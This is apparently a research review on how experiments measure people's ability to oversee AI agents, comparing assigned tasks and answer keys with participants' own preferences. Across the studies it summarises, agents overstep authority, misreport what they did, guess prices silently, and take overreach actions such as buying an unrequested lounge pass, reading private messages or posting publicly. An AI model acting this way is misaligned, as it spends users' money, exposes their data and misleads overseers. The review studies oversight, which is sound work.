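Social scientists have also checked vignettes, short descriptions of imagined situations, against what people do. One of the most favourable results comes from Switzerland, where some towns used to hold referendums on individual foreign residents' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) gave a sample from the same population similar descriptions of invented applicants and asked whom they would accept. The researchers varied characteristics such as country of origin and education, and compared each characteristic's effect on the survey answers with its effect on the real votes.

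The survey results were close to those of the referendums. In the best version, which showed two applicants side by side, the estimated effects were on average within two percentage points of the referendum effects. This is good evidence that people's imagined choices can show what influences their real ones.

In *Walking the Talk?*, Pager and Quillian (2005) compared how employers in Milwaukee treated job applicants with what they said in a survey. Young men posing as applicants applied for entry-level jobs with 350 employers, and some presented a criminal record for a drug offence. Employers called back 17% of the white applicants with a record and 5% of the black ones. Months later, about 200 of the same employers answered a telephone survey that described a similar applicant with a record. Around 60% said they would be likely to hire him, whether the survey described him as black or white.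 Employers who sounded more willing in the survey were no more likely to have called back an applicant with a record.

The percentages are not directly comparable, because an employer can be willing to hire someone and still prefer another applicant. But this doesn't explain why race mattered so much in practice and not at all in the survey.

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What We Say and What We Do*, studied a choice between earning money and sparing another person painful electric shocks. When the question was hypothetical, 64% of people said they would never harm the other person for money. When the money was real and participants believed the shocks were too, 96% chose money at least some of the time. Part of this gap arises because the real task gave people repeated chances to choose the money. In a second experiment, the researchers described the imagined situation in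 more detail, including what participants stood to gain, and the answers moved closer to real behaviour.

### Why the errors go in different directions

The role-players seem to have been less careful than people with something to lose, while people answering questions about updates, hiring and electric shocks made themselves sound better than they were. These results are compatible when we consider which downsides were real for the participants.

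| Situation | Real for the participant | Imagined | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the doctor | The pressure to finish the task | The stolen password | Too little caution |
| Answering a question about updates | The wish to sound responsible | The interruption | Too much caution |
| Answering a question about shocks | The wish to sound decent | The money | Too much restraint |
| Judging applicants for citizenship | The effort of reading about them | The result of the vote | Little |

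The Swiss survey may have worked so well because the real decision also had few consequences for voters. Voting against an applicant was free and anonymous, and one vote rarely decided the result, so removing the consequences changed little. The employers' real decisions could have substantial consequences for them, and they had a reason to hide what influenced them, or may not have known what did. This explanation comes after the fact, and no single experiment has varied all these factors, but it fits the finding that hypothetical bias disappears when researchers tell people exactly what a good is worth to them.

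In an oversight study with an assigned profile, participants spend real time reading 40 bookings, but the overpriced flight is imaginary. This resembles playing the doctor, so the study would probably underestimate how often people stop an agent that is spending their own money. Asking people whether they would approve a $90 nonstop flight resembles the survey about updates. It would probably overestimate how often they stop such an agent, because answering takes no effort and the flight is the only thing on the page.

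### Which factors matter

Imagined situations may show which factors influence people better than they show how often people act. The Swiss survey and the results on updating habits support this, and the bank experiment is consistent with it. Role-players and people using their own accounts both ignored the missing padlock, mostly ignored the missing picture and took the warning page most seriously. But between the missing picture and the warning page, refusals rose by 37 percentage points among role-players and by 56 points among people using their own accounts. The signs appeared in a fixed order, which may have produced part of this rise in both groups.

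But the rule fails in the study of employers, where the survey missed a factor that more than tripled the rate of calls. It also fails for the details of update messages. The Swiss survey, by contrast, listed the important characteristics and required people to weigh them. The rule seems to work best when a factor is explicit, people are willing to admit that it matters, and noticing it takes little attention.

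Two oversight tools often differ in details that surveys test poorly, such as the wording or placement of a warning. Redmiles and colleagues mention that browser warnings that did best in surveys did not always do best when Google tested them on real users.

*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, reports a 2013 test in which Chrome showed users one of seven warnings at random when it couldn't confirm that a connection was secure. The researchers recorded 130,754 of these warnings, all shown while people were browsing for their own reasons. Users clicked through the standard warning 67.9% of the time and a copy of Firefox's warning 56.1% of the time.

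Other changes that seemed promising had little or no effect. Earlier experiments had found that people behave more considerately near images of watching eyes, so the researchers added a picture of a policeman staring at the user. People clicked through that version 68.9% of the time. The copied Firefox warning made people click twice to continue, but 98% of those who made the first click also made the second.

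These users had their own data at stake and still ignored more than half of the warnings. Many were probably right to, since a badly configured website can trigger the same warning as an attack. The experiment measured how often people continued but did not record which connections were dangerous. It could therefore show which warning stopped more people, but not which one helped them tell a real attack from a false alarm.

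## Oversight experiments with assigned tasks and profiles

In most experiments on overseeing AI agents, unlike in the Chrome test, researchers know what participants should catch because they assign the task and either plant faults in the agent's work or pick runs that contain them. Whether the results apply to people supervising their own agents depends largely on why something counts as a fault.

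### Faults of fact, instruction and taste

An agent that books a trip can go wrong in three ways:

- **Fault of fact:** the agent reports that a hotel offers free cancellation when it doesn't. This is wrong for any traveller.
- **Fault of instruction:** the agent goes over the $60 limit for a nonstop flight. This is an explicit violation of what the traveller wrote.
- **Fault of taste:** the agent books a room above a bar for someone who would hate that. This is an unstated violation, and another traveller might be delighted.

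For faults of fact, checking against a known standard is nearly the same as protecting one's own interests, since nobody wants a false claim about cancellation. For faults of taste, the two differ. A written profile turns tastes into instructions. Researchers who want to include a fault of taste in a study with an assigned task have to decide whose taste counts.

### Defects in code

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* used a coding agent to write six short Python functions of the kind a gym might need, such as one that totals members' bills. The researchers set the requirements and planted the defects. A third of the agent's solutions were correct, a third failed the supplied checks, and a third passed them despite a defect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

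Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In four more cases they recognised the defect but failed to fix it, so they detected about 45%. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that their final code met every requirement.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
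| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first status instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of defects fixed varied ninefold between tasks, but participants' confidence barely changed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix.

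Assigning the goal probably does little harm here. A refund has to come off the bill whatever the participant prefers, and whether or not they own the gym. A gym might conceivably want back-to-back classes merged, so that defect is closer to a failure to follow instructions, but the requirements still determine the right answer for every participant.

Participants were held back mostly by limited skill at checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond running the supplied checks, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and they misread it in five of those. For instance, entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the missing refunds, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the example bill would not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.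 People probably check their own code with the same skill.

Participants may not bring the same effort or suspicion to assigned tasks as to their own work. One said that "these tasks felt low stakes" and didn't seem to deserve much checking. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of this, but people who have just learned that their agent makes hidden mistakes are also more likely to look for them. The 39% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well people check code in a short study. It is less informative about programmers who have used an agent for months without trouble, or whose jobs depend on the result.

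### Questions with one right answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and keeps a log of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran assigned tasks with the agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of those participants noticed.

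A guessed price is a factual error, but the correct total also depended partly on what the user wanted. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use different figures: the average, the highest or the weekend price. In another task, the agent had to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site and found five of the six. One participant noticed and thought that was "probably good enough". The researchers adjusted the answer key when participants changed the task, and otherwise accepted the agent's default choices.

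In the later studies, every question had a right answer, and participants were told to imagine that they had asked it. The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Two thirds of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants recognised 39% of these with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was used with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who missed an error often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

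The third study built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the log. Readers can use the study's averages for time and confidence to calculate how many answers of each kind participants gave.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
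| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new interface, and the whole gain in accuracy comes from two fewer false alarms. The apparently large rise in d′, from about 1.4 to 2.2 with the usual correction for small numbers, therefore rests on two answers.

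The increase in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure of a wrong answer have less reason to check it again. The design may have contributed to this increase, since the researchers prepared the lists by hand and gave a requirement a green tick whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if it was not.

These hit rates measure how well people check facts, so assigning the questions probably distorts them little. The comparison between the interfaces is less reliable. Three participants disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own. Participants also said the list of assumptions would be more useful in everyday life than in the study. If the agent assumes that a family lives in Washington State, a participant with an imaginary family has no basis for objecting, but a real parent from Oregon would notice the mistake.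 The study may therefore have underestimated how much the new interface would help people with their own questions.

### Requests with written constraints

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) comes closer to giving participants a preference profile. In it, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six assigned tasks, some of which included detailed wishes. In one task, the user needed a morning flight from London to Amsterdam and a return flight that night. In another, the user wanted a week in Japan that included Mount Fuji, the Nara Deer Park and several other sights, with hotels costing at most 10,000 yen a night. Participants earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

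The assistant first wrote a plan for each task, and the researchers judged three of the six plans to be flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, about 13% on average distrusted a plan, whether it was flawed or sound. By this measure, they could not tell flawed plans from sound ones (d′ = 0).

The answer key explains part of this poor result. The flaws had little to do with what the user wanted. One plan combined two currency trades in a single step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but it is easy to forget. The plan for repaying a credit card also counted as flawed, although the assistant got the right result 78% of the time when it followed that plan automatically. Participants who trusted this plan were usually right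 about the outcome, but their trust counted as an error.

The trip to Japan is a better test of whether people enforce written wishes. The plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3–6% of the trips were correct when the assistant ran without supervision, compared with 22–23% when participants could approve or change each step. Most participants therefore failed to correct the trip, although some may have noticed the mismatch and been unable to fix it.

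Participants also spoiled work that was already correct. In one task, the assistant had to set an alarm for weekday mornings and change it for Thursday. It got this right 95% of the time on its own, but only 75–89% of the time when participants could edit its plan, its actions or both.

The result for Japan estimates how well people check an AI agent's choices against someone else's instructions, so it is relevant to travel agents and secretaries. Travellers planning their own holiday might do much better. Someone who has wanted to see Mount Fuji for years will notice that it is missing, while a participant has to compare two lists of attractions and may stop before the end.

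### Manipulative websites

In the experiments on code, web research and trips, the agent made its own mistakes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a website is designed to manipulate the agent and its user. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that allows data sharing. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern.

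Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight. They watched a recording of the agent at work and could let it continue, pause it or skip the task. Any personal information belonged to a fictional person, John Doe of Springfield, Illinois.

The researchers also wrote the answer key, which defined what counted as avoiding each pattern. On average across sites, participants avoided the pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing Operator. The results differ when the sites are grouped by what the key required.

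| What participants had to do | Sites | Avoided alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the instruction, such as choosing the basic plan | 5 | 92% | 100% |
| Choose a product without an advert or sales message | 5 | 89% | 97% |
| Protect John Doe's personal information | 6 | 41% | 62% |

These figures don't measure how often participants detected a problem. In earlier runs without a human overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings were similar, participants could succeed on 11 sites just by letting the video play. On the five sites where Operator had asked for a decision, people avoided the pattern 33% of the time when working alone and 54% when overseeing Operator.

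Participants often did not recognise the dark pattern and stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Oversight seems to have made people safer but slightly less aware of the danger. Each percentage for a single site comes from only about 11 people. Because every site was manipulative, the study has no false-alarm rate, and someone who skipped every task would have avoided most of the patterns.

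The answer key also depends on taste in several places. One task was to buy paper plates, and participants passed only if they avoided the plates labelled "300+ bought in past month". Someone might choose those plates because they are cheap, or sensibly take their popularity as a sign of quality. On another site, participants were asked to subscribe to a content creator, and a notice said that subscribing would share personal information with the site's partners. Participants passed only if they abandoned the task. Half did so when overseeing the agent, and a quarter when working alone.

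The rest may have overlooked the notice, not cared what happened to John Doe's email address, or accepted terms they also accept in their own lives, and the score is the same in each case. The privacy notices were probably harder to spot than the other patterns, so the table doesn't prove that people are careless with invented information.

The key also didn't cover some objections that participants had. One person accepted the bin bags Operator picked, but later looked at the website again and thought they might be too small. The bags had nothing to do with the dark pattern, so accepting them didn't count as a mistake.

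The clearest result comes from a site that added a second pack of paper towels to the basket. The task was to buy one pack, and 70% of the people working alone removed the second. Anyone could recognise the fault from the instruction, regardless of their own preferences about the product or privacy.

### Tastes that participants bring along

People keep their own preferences when they accept an assigned task. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five tasks involving made-up documents with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send email. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without showing a draft, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought a person should have reviewed it first.

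An answer key based on the instruction would count sending the email as acceptable and the students' objection as a false alarm, while one based on the students' own preferences would count sending it as misaligned. On a scale from 1 to 5, their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email, even though it came from a test account, and at most 2.85 for the other tasks. The students were answering a questionnaire, so the result doesn't show how many would have stopped the agent in time.

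The same conflict appears in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), where eight people supervised agents on five assigned tasks. In two trials, participants failed to identify an error in a hotel booking. The agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which the researchers conceded was "not objectively wrong". They then built a mathematical model of when an agent should ask for confirmation, assuming that every output is clearly correct or incorrect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* likewise dropped ambiguous tasks after its first study. Excluding ambiguous cases makes scoring easier but removes many of the choices for which people may need oversight most.

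Faults of this kind matter to users. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They found agents that overstepped their authority, misreported what they had done, or used up time and money without making progress. They excluded cases in which the agent lacked the ability to solve a problem. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. The study did not test whether the users would notice these failures. But if their ratings are right, experiments with conspicuous or minor faults will overestimate how good people are at oversight.

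### Where assignment threatens the estimate

| Kind of fault | Example | What a miss may mean | Threat from assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The ignored refunds in *Looks Fine to Me* | The participant lacked the skill, effort or suspicion to find it | Small, unless participants try less hard than they would for themselves |
| Instruction | The wrong itinerary in *Plan-Then-Execute* | The participant forgot the request or stopped checking | Moderate, because people have to learn a stranger's wishes |
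| Taste | The data-sharing notice in the study by Tang and colleagues | The participant overlooked it, didn't care or didn't mind | Large, because the answer key may be wrong about the participant |

A larger sample or a better interface would not help with faults of taste, or with the unrequested airport call in Yan's assigned day of tasks, because the answer key itself is uncertain in these cases. A tool can even appear to work worse because it helps people see what they are agreeing to. Suppose a new interface displays the data-sharing notice in large type, and participants read it, decide they don't mind and subscribe. The study would record a miss for each of them, even though they made an informed choice.

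## Oversight experiments with participants' own preferences

Researchers who ask participants beforehand whether they mind sharing an email address can distinguish people who overlooked a data-sharing notice from those who read it and didn't care. Several experiments with AI start from what participants themselves choose, value or believe, but most don't measure whether people catch misaligned actions.

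### Swapped choices

Researchers studying choice blindness secretly replace something a person chose with something they rejected. In the original experiments, people chose between faces and then had to justify their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether the same thing happens when people judge AI output. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 conversations and picked the better of two AI responses for each. After ten of these choices, they were shown one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. In four of those ten cases, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

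Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen a response that explained how the name Lucifer became linked to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

| What participants wrote after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps |
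|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

AI models did most of this sorting, so the shares are approximate, but they suggest that participants clearly adopted the swapped response in only about a fifth of cases. In another third, participants still held their original preference and gave their original reasons for it while a different text was on the screen, perhaps because they didn't reread it.

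Some participants may also have noticed the swaps without objecting, which in an oversight tool would have the same effect as approval. Nine participants who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, although the questionnaire may have given them the idea. Together with the 11 who objected, they bring the share of participants who showed some awareness to 40%.

People are better at noticing reversals of their moral attitudes, detecting 33–50% of them in earlier experiments that Wu cites. People probably care more about their moral views than about a stranger's conversation with a chatbot, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

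Participants in the AI experiment probably had weak preferences, since they agreed with existing judgments of the same responses only 56% of the time. But unreliable choices alone can't explain why they objected to so few swaps. If a fifth of the original choices went against participants' real preferences, as the retests of AI judgments described earlier roughly imply, then 40 of the 200 swaps would have displayed the response they really preferred. Even if all 18 objections came from the other 160 swaps, participants would have caught only 11% of those. However, someone who finds two responses about equally good also has little reason to remember which one they picked.

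The page also made checking difficult because it showed only one response and nothing to compare it with. Many oversight tools keep the user's request on screen next to the agent's work.

The swap also changed the record of a choice, which is different from an agent acting against a preference. In the travel study, the equivalent would be a page headed "You chose this flight" that lists the 6 a.m. departure instead of the 10 a.m. one. To object, the participant would have to remember their choice and contradict the software, whereas they could flag a 6 a.m. booking simply because they disliked it. The 9% is therefore a poor estimate of how many misaligned actions people would catch.

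If researchers record a participant's preference wrongly in the answer key and ask the participant to confirm it, the participant may well do so. The participant can also come to hold the wrongly recorded preference. Wu cites experiments in which swapping what people had chosen influenced their later choices of faces and their voting intentions.

### Approving text in one's own name

A much larger experiment comes closer to supervising an agent, because participants had to approve text meant to express their own views. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults give their opinions on political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from one of these, and participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only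 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own.

Other people then rated how the writers came across, without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warning them about such effects did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it.

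Unedited paragraphs can't all be counted as misses, because an average shift of 4.5 points doesn't show which paragraphs misrepresented their writers. Some writers may have accepted a slightly stronger stance because the text was also clearer and more informative. Others may have stated their opinion badly in their own paragraph, which the study used as the standard. When writers preferred the AI version, they said 52% of the time that it reflected their opinion better.

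Röttger and colleagues take the failure of the warnings as evidence that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. This seems too strong, because a writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still miss an exaggerated sentence. Highlighting those sentences would be a better test.

### Choosing an advisor

Researchers can also infer what people want from their general values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people complete a 21-item questionnaire, rating how similar they were to people with various values. Participants then read eight dilemmas that each set two values against each other, and compared replies from three AI advisors. The researchers treated the option that matched the participant's higher-scoring of the two values as the decision their values favoured.

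In one dilemma, the user has to choose between going to a best friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The table shows the advisors' replies to someone who scored higher on caring for close friends than on achievement, and how often participants chose each advisor across all eight dilemmas.

| What matches the participant's values | Advice | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
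| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Your friend needs you there | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It will make you look composed and reliable | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home and prepare | You will be a better friend if you aren't exhausted | 40% |

Participants chose whom they would want to ask, and they didn't have to judge whether the advice matched their values. If a study counted advice against a participant's values as misaligned, the most popular choice would look like a mistake, even though participants may have known that the advice didn't match their values. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative when it rests on concerns they share.

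The answer key may also have been wrong. Someone who cares more about friends than success might still stay home before a big presentation, in which case the third advisor agreed with their decision. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the value profile may not match what people would decide. The profile is also coarse, because its 21 items cover ten values. Most values therefore depend on about two answers, and changing one answer could reverse a close ranking.

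Participants then considered new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisors would do, and they no longer preferred the third advisor. They declined to use any advisor in 12% of cases when they could consult it, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The comparison between consulting and acting is the fairest because both used the same six tasks.

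Declining resembles a response criterion more than sensitivity, because it prevents helpful actions as well as misaligned ones. People with stronger values declined more often. The third of participants whose competing values differed most declined in 17% of their choices about consulting, compared with 5% for the third whose values differed least. The people whose values give the clearest answer key may therefore be among the least willing to use an agent.

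The preparation for this experiment also provides some evidence about assigned preferences. Before the main study, 42 other people read the replies and identified which option and which value each one supported. The researchers required at least 85% of these judgments to be correct. They also required people who prioritised a value and people who didn't to recognise it at rates within five percentage points of each other.

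This suggests that people can recognise a value they don't share, at least when a reply argues from that value in every sentence. But the researchers selected replies that passed the test, so the result doesn't show that sharing a value never helps. The test is also rough, because with 408 judgments in all, chance alone could produce a gap of four or five points between the two groups, even if the judgments were divided evenly between them.

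The readers had more trouble telling apart two replies that gave different reasons for the same advice. They rated such pairs 3 on average, on a scale from 1 (the same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons). Participants in the main study may also have barely noticed the difference between the first two advisors.

### Personalised for someone else

Preferring a personalised reply is even weaker evidence of detection when the reply is personalised for someone else. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants each read ten everyday situations, with a personalised and an ordinary assistant reply to each. They chose the personalised reply as more appropriate 62% of the time.

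However, the personalised replies were based on the preferences of invented users, about whom participants knew nothing. Participants therefore weren't judging by an assigned profile, but the replies weren't tailored to them either. The personalised assistant may just have been more tactful, since participants often rejected suggestions that came at a bad moment and liked assistants that asked before acting. Xuan and colleagues treat the 62% figure as descriptive.

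The second experiment did use participants' own preferences. The same people had ten interactions with an assistant and gave feedback after each. The assistant learned from the feedback in one group, ignored it in another, and alternated between the two in a third. People whose assistant learned rated it higher on trust, comfort and satisfaction, but each group had only about 11 people.

The alternating group is the most interesting for oversight because several of its members could tell which interactions reflected their earlier feedback. The researchers relied on ratings and interviews. Since they knew when the assistant was ignoring feedback, they could instead have asked participants to flag those replies and calculated hit and false-alarm rates.

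### Agents that people helped to build

People may judge an agent more generously if they helped to make it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that represented their household energy preferences. Each participant corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own in three situations, and had the description revised if the answers were too different.

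Afterwards, ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell then compared the participants' and agents' answers to new questions. Agreement ranged from complete for some participants to almost none for others. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power is available. Whenever an agent and its participant took opposite sides on this question, the agent was in favour and the participant against. Participants worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents focused on the benefits to the electricity grid.

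These participants never saw their agents' answers to the new questions, so they could not have overlooked misaligned ones. They had formed their opinion during the interview, where they could get most mismatches fixed. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the agents were aligned, and the gap between satisfaction and agreement doesn't measure how often participants missed misaligned answers.

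Participants' views also changed during the study. Four described an answer from their agent as better than their own, and some changed their minds to match it. One participant opposed a social tariff, a cheaper energy rate for households that struggle with bills, so the revised agent opposed it too, but the participant was neutral when a later question involved such a tariff. The comparison counted this as a disagreement, although the agent was following the participant's earlier view.

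For this reason, Fell argues that the later survey can't provide a stable standard. But random changes of mind would be unlikely to make the agents consistently err toward slower charging. The survey can therefore still reveal a bias even if participants' answers are unstable, though the sample is too small to estimate how common such a bias is.

### Preferences that form during use

Sometimes people discover what they want only when the agent runs into a problem. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that invites speakers to a seminar and schedules them. It proposes each step, drafts the emails and follows written rules, such as when to stop chasing someone who doesn't reply. Ten participants used it on two consecutive days to schedule four speakers, with an AI model writing the speakers' replies. Participants could edit the emails and rules as they went.

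In an example from the researchers, a speaker asks to present by Zoom, and no rule covers this. The system stops and asks the organiser, whose answer becomes a new rule. Participants had similar experiences, and one said that requests for funding or a new date "forced me to think about how I would handle that".

An answer key written on the first morning would not mention Zoom. If the agent agreed to the request without asking, the researchers couldn't tell whether that was misaligned. A key written at the end would cover Zoom, but it would depend on which requests came up and how the system presented them. The experiment shows people forming and stating preferences as they use the system. It provides less evidence of how often they reverse preferences they already had.

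Participants also changed how they supervised the system. Their average self-rated reliance on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. One planned to spend less time reading individual replies on the second day and to check the overview of messages instead. This may have been sensible, since the system had learned their rules and flagged unusual cases. But the study didn't measure how many mistakes participants missed, so it can't show whether they relaxed too much.

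Two organisers also used the system for three real events, approving every action themselves. They had prepared by simulating the invitations with real candidates' names, but they adjusted their rules and tone in response to real replies.

### What the answer key leaves open

| Study | Standard for what participants wanted | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | The response they had just chosen | They may have had no real preference |
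| Röttger and colleagues | How readers understood their own paragraph | They may have expressed themselves badly |
| Park and colleagues | Their general values | They may decide differently in a particular case |
| Xuan and colleagues, second experiment | Their feedback on earlier replies | It may not apply to the next situation |
| Fell | Their answers to a later survey | They may have changed their minds |
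| Long and colleagues | Rules they wrote or accepted during use | The rules may not cover the next problem |

When participants use their own preferences, they can object for reasons that no researcher would have written into a profile, such as needing the car in a hurry. They can also accept a distortion because they like the rest of the text, or decide that they don't want an agent to act for them at all. An oversight tool has to work for people who do any of these things, but a study that assigns a fixed profile excludes most of these behaviors.

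But this freedom makes errors harder to identify. Wu had the most reliable standard, because the software recorded which response each participant clicked, though a click doesn't measure how much the participant cared. In the other studies, a disagreement between the AI and the standard could also mean that the standard was wrong. None of the six studies provides both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for misaligned actions, so we can't tell from them whether people protect their own preferences better than assigned ones.

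## Oversight experiments that allow scoring by both standards

Researchers who assign a task and also record what each participant would want can score the same decision twice, once by the task and once by the participant's own preferences. Yan asked about those preferences before the simulated day began, while Zhang and colleagues asked after participants had chosen between two messages. In both studies, the choice of standard changes how well participants seem to have done.

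### A scripted day under three kinds of supervision

Yan's 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a morning, an afternoon and an evening. The assistant had to sort out the inbox and calendar, get the user to the airport and finish planning a trip. These goals required 11 of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Participants did not see these labels.

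One group decided whether to allow or deny each of the 18 actions. A second group decided on only ten, because a model had reviewed all 18 in advance and cleared the other eight to run automatically. The third group wrote a rule for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule was "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

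| How participants supervised | People | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 59.6% |
| Decided on actions that a model escalated | 44 | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 39.6% |

Nearly all required actions went ahead in every group. The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between them and the group that decided on everything remained statistically significant, but the difference between them and the group with the model was no longer significant.

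Their rules did little to stop the assistant because 114 of the 140 were "ask me first". The group with rules faced 245 overreach actions. The rules blocked 31, allowed 15, and referred the other 199 to participants, who approved 133 of them (67%). The group that decided on every action approved only 40%. Selection explains part of this gap, since people with a "never" rule received no prompts in that category. But even with the 31 automatic blocks counted as refusals, 60% of the overreach actions went ahead in the group with rules.

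The two standards conflict especially clearly in the group with the model. The model escalated all seven overreach actions and only three required ones, so by the task standard it missed no overreach. Participants then approved 46% of the overreach it had escalated. By the task standard, each of these approvals reversed a correct escalation. But the model had information only about the task, not about what each participant minded, so some of the approvals probably reflected preferences it could not have taken into account.

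### The same approvals by both standards

The table gives the share of participants who approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Overreach action | Decided on every action | Model escalated it | Own rule was "ask me first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
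| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Under the task standard, every one of these approvals is a miss, even those for the airport call. This is more plausible for the public post, since most people refused it and a burglar might read it. But the 21% who approved it may include people who announce all their holidays online anyway.

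The airport call is a doubtful entry in the answer key. Removing it would raise the blocking rate from 60% to 68% for people who decided on everything, from 54% to 60% for those with the model, and from 40% to about 45% for those with rules. The ranking would stay the same.

Replacing the whole standard changes the results more. Before the day began, participants answered eight questions about what an assistant should do, two for each category. One question described an assistant that decides, without being asked, to buy an optional add-on or pass for a trip. Participants could answer "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Yan compared these answers with what happened to the matching actions. Agreement was 75.2% in the group that decided on everything and 74.1% in the group with the model. After adjustment, agreement in the group with rules was 3.3 points lower than in the group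 with the model (confidence interval from 10.8 points lower to 4.2 points higher).

By the task standard, writing rules gave much weaker protection than having a model review the actions, but by the preference standard the two did not differ reliably. This doesn't prove that the tools serve people's preferences equally well, because the interval still allows for a sizeable disadvantage. Someone choosing between the tools would therefore need to decide which standard matters before reading the results.

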